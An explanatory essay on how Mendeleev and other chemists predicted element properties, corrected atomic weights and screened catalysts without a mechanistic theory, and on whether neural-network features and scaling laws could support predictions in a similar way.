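# Prediction before mechanism: the periodic table, valence rules and catalyst screening, and whether neural networks can be classified in the same way

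## What chemists could predict before they could explain it

Chemists made some of their best-known predictions before anyone knew what atoms are made of. Between about 1860 and 1910, they forecast the properties of elements that nobody had isolated, worked out how many different compounds a given set of atoms could form, and found a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up) for making ammonia on an industrial scale. They had no mechanistic theory, meaning one that derives a system's behaviour from its parts and how they interact. People who study neural networks, the trained programs behind today's AI systems, seem to be in a similar position. They have found many regularities but have no theory that explains those regularities in large networks.

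### What the chemists had to work with

The most important instrument was the balance. By breaking down magnesium oxide and weighing its components, a chemist could find that it was 60% magnesium and 40% oxygen. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an online collection of historical papers, uses this case to show why early atomic weights, the masses of atoms relative to a standard, were so unreliable. The percentages don't show how many atoms of each element are in the compound. Suppose an oxygen atom weighs 16 on some agreed scale. If magnesium oxide has one atom of each element, a magnesium atom weighs 24. If it has two magnesium atoms for every oxygen atom, a magnesium atom weighs 12. Chemists therefore needed a compound's formula to calculate an atomic weight, and for decades they partly guessed the formula. Many avoided guessing by tabulating "equivalents", the weights in which elements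 combine, which required no assumptions about atoms.

In September 1860 chemists from across Europe met at Karlsruhe to sort this out. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology puts the attendance at 127. They reached no agreement, but they went home with a pamphlet by the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro, who had revived Amedeo Avogadro's 1811 hypothesis that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. If that is right, two gases' densities are in the same ratio as the weights of their molecules, so a chemist can work out the relative weights of molecules without knowing their formulas. Oxygen accounts for 16 of water's molecular weight of 18, 16 of carbon monoxide's 28, and 32 of carbon dioxide's 44. Its share never falls below 16 in any compound, so 16 is the weight of one oxygen atom.

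The German chemist Lothar Meyer, who was there, later said that "the scales fell from my eyes". He built Cannizzaro's ideas into a textbook in 1864. Dmitri Mendeleev, a Russian who attended at 26, presented his periodic table in 1869 and, according to the Science History Institute's magazine Distillations, never hid his debt to the pamphlet. In *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, a lecture he gave in London in 1889, Mendeleev used a few numbers to show what the new weights had changed. Potassium, rubidium and caesium were 39, 85 and 133 on both the old and new scales. Calcium, strontium and barium were 40, 87 and 137 on the new scale, each slightly above the corresponding element in the first group. Their old equivalents were 20, 43.5 and 68.5, which do not show this pattern.

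Chemists could also measure the density of a solid or a vapour, melting points, the heat needed to warm a gram of metal by one degree, and the yield of a reaction. They inferred valence, the number of bonds an atom of an element usually forms, from the formulas of oxides and chlorides. A silver atom combines with one chlorine atom and a cadmium atom with two, so their valences are one and two. Here are five elements in order of atomic weight, with the figures Mendeleev gave in his lecture. He wrote every oxide with two atoms of the metal to make the oxygen count easy to follow.

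| Element | Atomic weight | Density | Oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 108 | 10.5 | Ag₂O |
| Cadmium | 112 | 8.6 | Cd₂O₂ |
| Indium | 113 | 7.4 | In₂O₃ |
| Tin | 118 | 7.2 | Sn₂O₄ |
| Antimony | 120 | 6.7 | Sb₂O₅ |

Nobody could explain why the oxygen count rose by exactly one at each step. The electron, the nucleus and quantum mechanics were still unknown, and the reality of atoms remained controversial until the beginning of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry* (2011). Mendeleev believed that something in an element persists through every reaction, but he wrote that "only a numerical value is known" for it, the atomic weight (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*). Twenty years after his first table, he told a London audience that "we do not comprehend the rationale of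 the periodic law". This didn't trouble him much, and he pointed out that physicists had used gravitation for two centuries without understanding its cause.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1858 | August Kekulé argues that a carbon atom forms four bonds |
| 1860 | Chemists meet at Karlsruhe; Cannizzaro's pamphlet circulates |
| 1869 | Mendeleev presents his periodic table |
| 1874 | Van 't Hoff and Le Bel propose that carbon's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron |
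| 1897 | J. J. Thomson describes the electron |
| About 1910 | Chemists at the German firm BASF find an iron catalyst for ammonia |
| 1911 | Ernest Rutherford infers that the atom has a small, dense nucleus |
| 1913 | Niels Bohr models electrons in orbit around the nucleus; Henry Moseley ties an element's place in the table to its nuclear charge |
| 1916 | G. N. Lewis proposes that a chemical bond is a shared pair of electrons |
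| 1926 | Erwin Schrödinger publishes the wave equation |
| 1927 | Walter Heitler and Fritz London use quantum mechanics to explain the bond in a hydrogen molecule |

Fifty-eight years separate Mendeleev's table from a quantum account of the simplest bond there is.

### Three ways to predict without a mechanism

The achievements of this period rest on methods that have little in common apart from the missing theory.

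Mendeleev's method was ordered classification. He arranged the elements by a quantity he could measure, observed how their other properties changed along the row, and filled gaps by interpolation, estimating unknown values from the known values on either side. For example, averaging the values for indium and antimony in the table above gives estimates for tin of an atomic weight of 116.5, a density of about 7 and an oxide with four oxygens, all close to the truth or exactly right. Mendeleev predicted the properties of gallium, scandium and germanium in much the same way before anyone had found them.

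Mendeleev argued that the elements are separate points and that no smooth curve can represent them. Silver forms AgCl and cadmium forms CdCl₂, with no room for an element between the two, whereas a continuous curve would lead a chemist to expect new elements anywhere along it. A gap in the table is meaningful because the elements are separate in this way. Atomic weight was still a poor way to count gaps, because weights rise by uneven steps and a chemist could not be sure how many places a wide step concealed. Chemists had no firm test for whether any gaps remained below the heaviest known element until they switched to atomic number, the count of protons in the nucleus, which their international union adopted as the ordering principle in 1923.

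With a combination rule, chemists can make predictions without interpolating any measured quantity. They assign each kind of part a fixed number of connections and list every arrangement that respects those numbers. If carbon forms four bonds and hydrogen one, then four carbons and ten hydrogens fit together in exactly two ways, so there should be two isomers (different compounds made of the same atoms in the same numbers), and there are two butanes. The prediction is a complete list, so a third butane would refute it. The count was right even though the people who drew these arrangements as diagrams were cautious about what the lines stood for. Alexander Crum Brown, whose notation of 1864 is the ancestor of the modern one, warned that he meant to show "merely the chemical position of the atoms" and not their physical position.

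Chemists also used screening, which means testing many candidates with one standard test, the assay, and keeping the best. The BASF chemists ran thousands of such trials before they settled on iron with a few promoters, small additions that make a catalyst more active or longer-lasting. This is prediction only in a loose sense, because the only forecast is that a material which does well in a small test reactor will also do well in a factory. But screening requires only a supply of candidates and a cheap assay that tracks performance in the factory.

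### Neural networks, and the theory they lack

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A program turns the input, such as a sentence or a picture, into numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then passes the results to the next layer. The adjustable multipliers are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The intermediate results are called activations. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers don't write the procedures that the finished network uses.

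Researchers describe trained networks in several ways, including by their features and capabilities. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. If all the activations of one layer are treated as the coordinates of a point, and French sentences consistently push that point in one direction, that direction is a feature for French. To find many features at once, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a candidate feature, and the dictionary is an inventory of them. A capability, by contrast, is a kind of task that a model can perform, such as translating text or debugging code, and researchers measure it from outside with tests.

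The best-known regularity is the scaling law, a fitted curve relating a model's error or score to its size, data or computing power. In its simplest form the curve is L = a × N^(−α), where L is the error on text the model has not seen, N is the number of weights, and a and α are constants fitted to past models. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about a fifth. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows why the error falls in this way or what sets the exponent. Engineers can extrapolate the curve within one family of networks, but they cannot yet reliably calculate it in advance from the data and the design.

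Mendeleev could not look inside an atom, but a researcher with access to a neural network can record every weight and activation. The people who built the network also chose its architecture, training data, objective and the rule for updating its weights. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining networks to complexity, since all these ingredients interact in interdependent ways across an enormous number of dimensions. With a mechanistic theory, researchers could derive how a trained network will behave on an input nobody has tried, and which internal parts will produce that behavior. With a fuller theory, they could predict which features will form and what the scaling exponent will be from the data and design alone.

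Theorists have something like this for a few drastically simplified networks, but nobody has it for a large trained model. Two of the teams that tried hardest to get it by taking models apart have shifted their focus. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components. Researchers disagree about whether a theory will eventually come.

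The lack of an explanation does not necessarily rule out prediction. Simon and colleagues list several physical laws, including Kepler's and Boyle's, that were known as regularities before they were explained. Existing inventories of neural networks' features and test scores may therefore support some predictions, as the periodic table did. Could someone compare the features found in several models, notice a gap, and describe an unseen feature, including which inputs will activate it? Could someone use a model's scores on fifty tests to predict its score on a different kind of test?

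The periodic table had the advantage of classifying elements, which are natural kinds. Members of a natural kind share many properties, so you can learn about the rest by studying one. All samples of pure tin, for example, melt at the same temperature. The instances of an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may or may not share properties in this way.

### What will count as a successful prediction

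Long before 1869, chemists had formulas that fitted the atomic weights. Mendeleev quotes one from the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, in which fluorine is 19, chlorine is 19 + 16.5 = 35.5, bromine is 19 + 2 × 16.5 + 28 = 80, and iodine is 2 × 19 + 2 × 16.5 + 2 × 28 = 127. All four results match the measured weights, and Mendeleev called the relationship "really striking". But Dumas could choose three constants and their multipliers to fit only four numbers. His formula is accommodation, the fitting of facts already known, rather than prediction of facts not yet known, and chemists could not use it to learn anything about a fifth element.

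Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) contrasts the views of William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, while Mill thought that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, calls Whewell's view the predictivist thesis and traces it back to Leibniz. Maher argues for it with an example about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results correctly and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all hundred before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone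 would trust the second person about the last toss, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2^99, and it is more likely that the person has some reliable method, however odd.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo seems to have the better account of why this works. She argues that a claim earns support by passing a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Whether the claim came before the data is only a rough guide to severity. A class's average exam mark, for example, is calculated entirely from the marks, and they still fully support it. The problem arises when someone can search through many hypotheses after seeing the data. One study compared many infant experiences, including weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, as chance alone would produce from that many comparisons. Searching for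 patterns in a dictionary of many thousands of features carries the same risk on a larger scale.

In this report, a prediction about elements or neural networks is successful if its author stated it beforehand, it was specific, it could have failed, and it came true. The forecaster must not have seen or used the result before making the prediction, but the result may already exist, such as a test score that someone else has recorded. A specific prediction gives a number with a range, or a plain yes or no. The requirement that a prediction could have failed excludes those that any sensible guess would have matched, so predicting that a larger model will score somewhat better than a smaller one counts for almost nothing.

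Mendeleev's 1869 paper contains both a correct prediction and an incorrect one. He wrote that chemists should expect unknown elements resembling aluminium and silicon, with atomic weights between 65 and 75. Chemists later found gallium (69.7) and germanium (72.6) in that range. He also wrote that the atomic weight of tellurium must lie between 123 and 126 and could not be 128, but it is 127.6.

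## How Mendeleev calculated the properties of unknown elements

In 1869 Mendeleev published little more than atomic weights for the undiscovered elements resembling aluminium and silicon. In 1871 he added a density, an oxide and a list of chemical reactions for each. Most of the numbers come from simple averages that are easy to recalculate with the atomic weights of the time, though choosing which elements to average took more judgement.

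### Finding the gaps

Mendeleev began by ordering the elements by atomic weight. This order alone doesn't reveal any gaps, because uneven steps in weight are normal. The eight-unit step from calcium (40) to titanium (48) and the ten-unit step from zinc (65) to arsenic (75) therefore don't stand out.

He then lined up the elements that form similar compounds, relying mainly on their oxides. His *The Principles of Chemistry, Volume II* (English edition, 1897) lists eight types of oxide, from R₂O to RO₄, where R stands for any element. Each type corresponds to a group, or column of the table. Many elements form several oxides, so Mendeleev used the salt-forming oxide with the most oxygen. That rules out peroxides such as Na₂O₂, which break down easily and would have put sodium in the wrong column. Here is his 1871 table without the top row (hydrogen), the bottom rows and the eighth group, which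 holds iron, platinum and similar metals.

| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI | VII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide | R₂O | RO | R₂O₃ | RO₂ | R₂O₅ | RO₃ | R₂O₇ |
| Row 2 | Lithium 7 | Beryllium 9.4 | Boron 11 | Carbon 12 | Nitrogen 14 | Oxygen 16 | Fluorine 19 |
| Row 3 | Sodium 23 | Magnesium 24 | Aluminium 27.3 | Silicon 28 | Phosphorus 31 | Sulphur 32 | Chlorine 35.5 |
| Row 4 | Potassium 39 | Calcium 40 | **gap** | Titanium 48 | Vanadium 51 | Chromium 52 | Manganese 55 |
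| Row 5 | Copper 63 | Zinc 65 | **gap** | **gap** | Arsenic 75 | Selenium 78 | Bromine 80 |
| Row 6 | Rubidium 85 | Strontium 87 | Yttrium 88 | Zirconium 90 | Niobium 94 | Molybdenum 96 | **gap** |
| Row 7 | Silver 108 | Cadmium 112 | Indium 113 | Tin 118 | Antimony 122 | Tellurium 125 | Iodine 127 |

Mendeleev put arsenic in group V because its highest oxide is As₂O₅ and it behaves like phosphorus. Arsenic was the next heaviest known element after zinc, so this placement leaves two empty places between them. It also puts selenium in the same group as sulphur, and bromine in the same group as chlorine. A strict sequence without gaps would have put arsenic with aluminium in group III, selenium with silicon and bromine with phosphorus. Titanium forms TiO₂, so placing it by its oxide leaves one empty place after calcium.

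Within a column, an element usually resembles the elements two rows above and below it more closely than those in adjacent rows. Potassium is much more like rubidium than like copper, and zinc is more like cadmium than like calcium.

Mendeleev had to correct some of the gaps in his first table. Le Moyne College's *Mendeleev's First Periodic Table*, an annotated translation of an 1869 abstract, includes question marks at weights of 45, 68 and 70. The ones at 68 and 70 line up with aluminium and silicon. The one at 45 follows calcium, but it is in a corner of the table with erbium, yttrium and indium, which all had the wrong atomic weights. By 1871 Mendeleev had moved that gap to its proper place between calcium and titanium and raised the weight of 70 to 72. He named the missing elements eka-boron, eka-aluminium and eka-silicon, using the Sanskrit word for "one" to mean one place beyond the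 known element.

### Averaging the neighbours

In his 1871 paper Mendeleev defined an element's position by four neighbours: the elements on either side of it in its row, and its nearest lighter and heavier relatives in its column. He held that its properties could be derived from theirs. In his textbook he demonstrated this with selenium, which chemists already knew. Its neighbours are sulphur (32), arsenic (75), bromine (80) and tellurium (127.5):

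(32 + 75 + 80 + 127.5) / 4 = 78.6, or about 79.

The measured weight was also 79. Mendeleev doubted the figure of 127.5 for tellurium and used 125 in the 1897 edition, which lowers the average to 78. A note to the main table in that edition suggests, by analogy, that selenium's true weight is slightly less than 79. The modern value is 78.97, so the measurement was more accurate than this average.

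Averaging the values for an element's two neighbours gives exactly the right result when the property changes by equal steps. Otherwise the error is half the difference between the two steps. Atomic weight rises by 47 from sulphur to selenium and by 48.5 from selenium to tellurium, so averaging sulphur and tellurium overestimates selenium's weight by 0.75. A chemist cannot check the steps directly for an unknown element, but can check them in the columns next to it.

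For eka-boron, that check would have shown that averaging down the column gives too high a figure in this part of the table. In the next column, calcium's relatives are beryllium (9.4) and strontium (87), whose average is 48, but calcium weighs only 40. Eka-boron's own column relatives are boron (11) and yttrium (88), and averaging them with calcium and titanium gives 46.75. Mendeleev used only the row. He wrote that eka-boron follows potassium (39) and calcium (40) and precedes titanium (48) and vanadium (51), so it should weigh about 44. The average of calcium and titanium is 44, and the average of all four row neighbours is 44.5. He didn't explain why he left out the column, although he did remark that the second row is not completely analogous to the fourth.

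The other two gaps are next to each other, so each missing element is a neighbour of the other. Mendeleev stated their weights as about 68 and 72 without any derivation. Campbell and Pulkkinen, who have studied how he used his table, reconstruct the calculation in two stages. They first average the three known neighbours of eka-aluminium, which are aluminium, zinc and indium: (27.3 + 65 + 113) / 3 = 68.4. They then use 68 as one of the four neighbours of eka-silicon, along with arsenic, silicon and tin:

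(68 + 75 + 28 + 118) / 4 = 72.25.

Both results round to Mendeleev's figures, but so do those of an easier method, which divides the gap between zinc (65) and arsenic (75) into three equal steps and gives 68.3 and 71.7. In 1904 Mendeleev described his method as finding intermediate points between two extremes, which fits the easier method at least as well. His published numbers don't show which method he used.

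It is also possible to treat both weights as unknown and solve for them together. If a is eka-aluminium and s is eka-silicon, the four-neighbour rule gives two equations:

4a = 27.3 + 65 + 113 + s

4s = 28 + 118 + 75 + a

The solution is a = 69.5 and s = 72.6, close to the modern weights of gallium (69.7) and germanium (72.6). There is no sign that Mendeleev did this calculation. Some of the agreement is luck, because the same equations with modern weights for the neighbours give 70.0 and 72.9.

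None of these predicted atomic weights was a very severe test, and the predicted densities were riskier. Anyone who accepted that two elements were missing between zinc and arsenic knew that their atomic weights were between 65 and 75, and a guess of 70 for both would have been less than 3 units out.

### Densities, and what chemists found

Mendeleev estimated densities from atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. He gave volumes of 11.5 for eka-aluminium and 13 for eka-silicon, citing the volumes of zinc (9), arsenic (14) and selenium (18) as his reason. Dividing atomic weight by volume gives a density of 68 / 11.5 = 5.9 for eka-aluminium and 72 / 13 = 5.5 for eka-silicon. He published these densities as approximately 6.0 and 5.5.

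Mendeleev must have done something besides averaging here. The mean volume of aluminium, zinc and indium is 11.6, close to his figure. But the mean for silicon, tin and arsenic is 13.7, and he never explained why he lowered it to 13. The change brought his predicted density closer to 5.47, the value chemists accepted for germanium in the 1890s, but slightly further from the modern value of 5.32.

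The same approach works for compounds. Mendeleev's tables give a volume of 45 for two units of silicon oxide and 43 for two units of tin oxide, so two units of eka-silicon oxide should have a volume of about 44. Their weight should be 2 × (72 + 32) = 208, which gives a density of 208 / 44, or about 4.7. In his 1889 lecture, Mendeleev reported that he had been certain of a density of about 4.7, and that the oxide prepared by Clemens Winkler, who discovered germanium, had a density of 4.703.

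The table below compares the predictions for two of the elements with modern measurements.

| Property | Eka-aluminium (predicted 1871) | Gallium (discovered 1875) | Eka-silicon (predicted 1871) | Germanium (discovered 1886) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density, g/cm³ | 6.0 | 5.91 | 5.5 | 5.32 |
| Oxide | Ea₂O₃ | Ga₂O₃ | EsO₂ | GeO₂ |
| Density of oxide, g/cm³ | 5.5 | 5.88 | 4.7 | 4.23 |
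| Boiling point of chloride | "volatile", no figure | 201 °C | under 100 °C | 86.5 °C |

Mendeleev's predicted atomic weights and densities for the elements are within about 4% of the modern values. His predicted oxide densities are less accurate, and the one he singled out in London is 11% higher than the modern figure for the common crystal form. Winkler's measurement of 4.703 made that prediction look more accurate than it was.

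Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium, found that its properties were close to those Mendeleev had predicted for eka-aluminium, except for the density. According to Moscow State University, he later measured the density again and got Mendeleev's value. This is a more impressive success than agreement at the first attempt, because the only reason to suspect the original measurement was that it disagreed with the prediction.

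Lars Fredrik Nilson discovered scandium in 1879, and it filled the gap after calcium. He gave its atomic weight as 44, the value Mendeleev had predicted for eka-boron; the modern value is 44.96. The chemist Per Teodor Cleve noticed the match and wrote to Mendeleev about it.

Mendeleev made another such forecast, with less confidence, in a footnote to the 1889 lecture. He described an element similar to tellurium that would come after bismuth, with an atomic weight of 212 and a density of about 9.3. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered this element, polonium, nine years later. Its most stable isotope has an atomic mass of 209, and its density is about 9.2.

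### A property that cannot be averaged

The four-neighbour rule fails badly for melting points. Gallium's neighbours are aluminium (which melts at 660 °C), indium (157 °C), zinc (420 °C) and germanium (938 °C). Their melting points average 544 °C, but gallium melts at 29.8 °C.

Better measurements of the neighbours would not have helped. The melting points in Mendeleev's 1897 table differ slightly (600, 176, 418 and 900 °C) but still average 524 °C. His figures for germanium's neighbours average 516 °C, which is nearly 400 degrees too low for germanium.

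Atomic weight always rises from left to right in these rows and from top to bottom in these columns, so a missing value has to lie between its neighbours. But melting points can rise or fall from one element to the next. The melting point falls by 390 degrees from zinc to gallium, then rises by 908 from gallium to germanium. The half-the-difference rule, which averages the values for zinc and germanium, therefore gives a melting point for gallium that is 649 degrees too high.

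For melting points, the table still offers a different clue, the pattern along a row. Two rows below eka-aluminium's, silver melts at 950 °C in Mendeleev's figures, cadmium at 320, indium at 176, tin at 232 and antimony at 432. Indium, which is in group III like eka-aluminium, has the lowest value. A chemist who expected eka-aluminium's row to follow a similar pattern would guess that it melts easily. Mendeleev did predict a low melting point, but he gave no figure, and the pattern could not have given him an accurate one.

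### How the oxides guided chemical predictions

Many of Mendeleev's predictions were about chemical behaviour, where he had no numbers to average. He compared oxides by how basic or acidic they are. Basic oxides react with acids to form salts, and acidic oxides react with bases. Along a row, the oxides change from strongly basic to strongly acidic. For example, sodium oxide reacts with water to form caustic soda, while sulphur trioxide forms sulphuric acid. Within a column of closely similar elements, the oxides generally become more basic towards the bottom.

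In the early 1870s Mendeleev added two lines of general formulas to the table, one showing the highest oxide of each group and the other its compound with hydrogen. A chemist could then read an unknown element's oxide formula from its column. *The Value of Completeness* (2022) links the line of oxides to Mendeleev's wish for a complete system, and argues that it guided his predictions for indium and eka-boron. Oxides suited this purpose better than hydrogen compounds because every group forms oxides, while only some form the gaseous hydrogen compounds he had in mind.

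Eka-boron is in group III, so its oxide should be Eb₂O₃. Mendeleev narrowed down how basic this oxide would be by comparing it with the oxides of neighbouring elements. Calcium oxide, on its left, is a strong base and titanium oxide, on its right, is a very weak one, so Eb₂O₃ should be between them. Calcium oxide is more basic than the magnesium oxide above it, and titanium oxide is more basic than the silicon oxide above it, so Eb₂O₃ should be more basic than the aluminium oxide above it. Mendeleev also expected it to be less basic than magnesium oxide, which is diagonally above it.

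Mendeleev used the difference between odd and even rows to predict how eka-silicon would behave. Elements in odd rows, such as zinc and tin, form volatile compounds with hydrocarbon groups, but chemists had failed to make such compounds with titanium, which is in an even row. Eka-silicon is in an odd row, so he predicted a compound, Es(C₂H₅)₄, that would boil at about 160 °C. The corresponding germanium compound boils at about 163 °C. He also predicted which reagents would dissolve eka-silicon's sulphide and which would make eka-aluminium's sulphide settle out of solution. Chemists could use these reactions to look for the elements in minerals.

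Mendeleev connected the two lines of formulas with a rule: if an element's highest hydrogen compound is RHₙ, its highest salt-forming oxide is R₂O₍₈₋ₙ₎. Selenium comes between arsenic, which forms AsH₃, and bromine, which forms HBr, so it should form H₂Se. Then n is 2, and the oxide is Se₂O₆, which simplifies to SeO₃. The rule also works for carbon (CH₄ and CO₂), nitrogen (NH₃ and N₂O₅) and chlorine (HCl and Cl₂O₇).

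The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald objected that the oxides in Mendeleev's line were often not the elements' typical oxides, and that some could not exist. Fluorine supports his objection, since it is in group VII and forms HF, but F₂O₇ does not exist. The formulas were more reliable for elements whose neighbours in the table followed the pattern, as those of eka-aluminium and eka-silicon did.

### Correcting the atomic weights of known elements

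Mendeleev also used the table to correct published atomic weights. An atomic weight is the equivalent multiplied by the valence, so a wrong guess at the valence could make the weight wrong by a factor of two or one and a half. He could check the guess against the table, because only one of the possible weights was likely to fall in an empty place with suitable neighbours.

Mendeleev's worked example in 1871 was indium. Its equivalent weight is about 38, and its highest oxide is weakly basic. Chemists had assumed the oxide was InO, which makes the atomic weight about 76. Mendeleev tried each possible oxide formula in turn.

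| Oxide | Atomic weight | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| R₂O | 38 | No: potassium (39) is already there, and the oxide would have to be a strong, soluble base |
| RO | 76 | No: group II has no empty place between zinc (65) and strontium (87) |
| R₂O₃ | 114 | Yes: there is an empty place between cadmium (112) and tin (118), and a weak base suits it |
| RO₂ | 152 | No: the empty place in group IV needs a weight of about 162 and a weakly acidic oxide |
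| R₂O₅ | 190 | No: the elements near this weight in group V have acidic oxides |

Mendeleev dismissed the two remaining oxide types, RO₃ and R₂O₇, without giving details. He therefore concluded that indium's atomic weight was about 114, close to the modern value of 114.8.

Measurements of indium's specific heat, the heat needed to warm one gram by one degree, confirmed the change. For most solid elements, the specific heat in calories multiplied by the atomic weight comes to about 6. Indium's specific heat is about 0.056, which gives 6.4 when multiplied by 114 but only 4.3 when multiplied by 76.

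Beryllium's specific heat suggested the wrong atomic weight. The element's equivalent weight is 4.5, so its atomic weight is 9 if the oxide is BeO and 13.5 if it is Be₂O₃. Most chemists preferred Be₂O₃, partly because beryllium oxide forms crystals like those of aluminium oxide. The specific heat, about 0.44, also seemed to support 13.5, since 0.44 × 13.5 = 5.9, close to the expected value of about 6, while 0.44 × 9 is only 4.0. But an element with an atomic weight of 13.5 would have to go between carbon (12) and nitrogen (14), where the table has no gap. With an atomic weight of 9, beryllium fits between lithium and boron, above magnesium.

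The argument went on for years, and Mendeleev recalled hearing that beryllium threatened the whole periodic law. Nilson and his colleague Otto Pettersson had produced some of the evidence for Be₂O₃, but they settled the argument against that formula by measuring the density of beryllium chloride vapour. The density matched a molecular weight of 80, as expected for BeCl₂, rather than the 120 expected for BeCl₃.

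Mendeleev had also suggested an independent test to a young chemist named Burdakov. When metal chlorides are dissolved in the same proportion of water, those with heavier molecules generally give denser solutions. The beryllium chloride solution had a density of 1.0138, between those of potassium chloride (1.0121, molecular weight 74.5) and magnesium chloride (1.0203, about 95), which again fits a molecular weight of 80. If the molecular weight were 120, the solution should have been denser than one of calcium chloride, whose molecular weight is 111.

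The accepted atomic weight of uranium was 120, which would have put it between tin and antimony, where the table had no space. Mendeleev doubled the weight to 240. This made uranium the heaviest known element and put it in group VI below tungsten, with the oxide UO₃. He told his London audience that the periodic law was his only reason for the change. Several chemists later confirmed the new weight, and the modern value is 238.

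| Element | Earlier weight | Mendeleev's weight | Modern weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beryllium | 13.5 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Yttrium | 60 | 88 | 88.9 |
| Indium | 75.6 | 113 | 114.8 |
| Cerium | 92 | 140 | 140.1 |
| Thorium | 118 | 231 | 232.0 |
| Uranium | 120 | 240 | 238.0 |

For each correction, Mendeleev only had to choose the right multiple from a short list, so he could have got any one of them right by luck. Getting six right by luck is less likely, although other chemists had already argued for the correct formulas of beryllium and thorium, and Mendeleev gave lanthanum an atomic weight of about 180 instead of 139.

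He also used the order of the elements to find smaller errors, where chemists had the right valence but a poor measurement. In 1869 the accepted weights were 200 for osmium, 197 for iridium, 198 for platinum and 196 for gold. The chemistry of these metals suggested that order, so their weights should have risen from osmium to gold. New measurements gave about 191 for osmium, 193 for iridium, 196 for platinum and 197 for gold. He used the same argument to reject a correct weight for tellurium.

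### Did the numbers come from the table?

In 2014 the philosopher Andrea Woody questioned whether Mendeleev could have got his numerical predictions from the table. Woody argued that the table puts elements in order but has no numerical scale. Knowing only that an element comes between zinc and arsenic, you can predict that its atomic weight is between 65 and 75, which is at most a "ballpark" prediction. To get 68 you have to do a calculation that isn't in the table. Woody contrasted the table with Lothar Meyer's graph of atomic volume against atomic weight, which has a numerical scale but does not clearly show where elements are missing.

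Scerri (2019), in *The Periodic Table and the Turn to Practice*, concluded that Woody's claims need qualification and that some are wrong. He pointed to what Mendeleev did, as in the selenium example, where the table shows which four elements to average. Campbell and Pulkkinen make the same reply in more detail, arguing that the layout guided the calculation because it put the relevant elements next to the gap. Meyer seems to have seen it this way too. In his textbook he wrote that an element's properties are, as a rule, the means of its neighbours' properties, and he credited this rule for the predictions of eka-boron and eka-aluminium.

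The reply seems right about what Mendeleev did. His 1871 paper defines the four neighbours by their places in the table and derives the properties from them. But Woody is right that the layout alone is not enough. Gallium has the same four neighbours whichever property a chemist wants, yet averaging their values gives about the right atomic weight and a melting point more than 500 degrees too high. The layout also doesn't show that the column should be left out for eka-boron. Mendeleev had to learn such things from the 63 elements he already knew.

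## Where the periodic table failed, and how much its predictions proved

Gallium, scandium and germanium are the predictions that people remember, but Mendeleev forecast at least a dozen other elements. For most of these he published little more than a name and an atomic weight. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev’s predictions*, lists ten of them, along with two that Mendeleev added in 1904. ("Dvi" and "tri" are Sanskrit for "two" and "three".)

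| Mendeleev's name | Predicted weight | What chemists found |
|---|---|---|
| Eka-manganese | 100 | Technetium, about 98 |
| Tri-manganese | 190 | Rhenium, 186.2 |
| Dvi-tellurium | 212 | Polonium, 209 |
| Dvi-caesium | 220 | Francium, 223 |
| Eka-tantalum | 235 | Protactinium, 231 |
| Eka-molybdenum | 140 | No relative of molybdenum; cerium has this weight |
| Eka-niobium | 146 | No relative of niobium; promethium is close |
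| Eka-cadmium | 155 | No relative of cadmium; europium and gadolinium are close |
| Eka-iodine | 170 | No relative of iodine; thulium is close |
| Eka-caesium | 175 | No relative of caesium; lutetium has this weight |
| Coronium | about 0.4 | Nothing |
| Ether | 0.17 | Nothing |

With the famous three, that makes eight successes and seven failures. Scerri, who defended the table against Woody, reviewed the same fifteen predictions in a 2007 book and called a success rate of half "clearly not outstanding". Stewart thinks this is too harsh. He counts the five failures between atomic weights 140 and 175 as one mistake repeated five times, and he excludes coronium and the ether because Mendeleev did not base those predictions on the properties of any known element, which leaves eight successes and one error.

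Other counts differ. The historian William Brock listed nine later predictions, five right and four wrong. Mendeleev's 1904 table also has six blanks between hydrogen and helium that neither Scerri nor Stewart counts. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, give no total, but they add some errors about elements that do exist. For instance, Mendeleev expected hydrogen sulphide to precipitate scandium from solution, and it doesn't. They also deny him credit for predicting gallium's low melting point. On their reading, he expected a value between those of aluminium and indium, and argued for a low one only in 1879, when chemists already had the metal.

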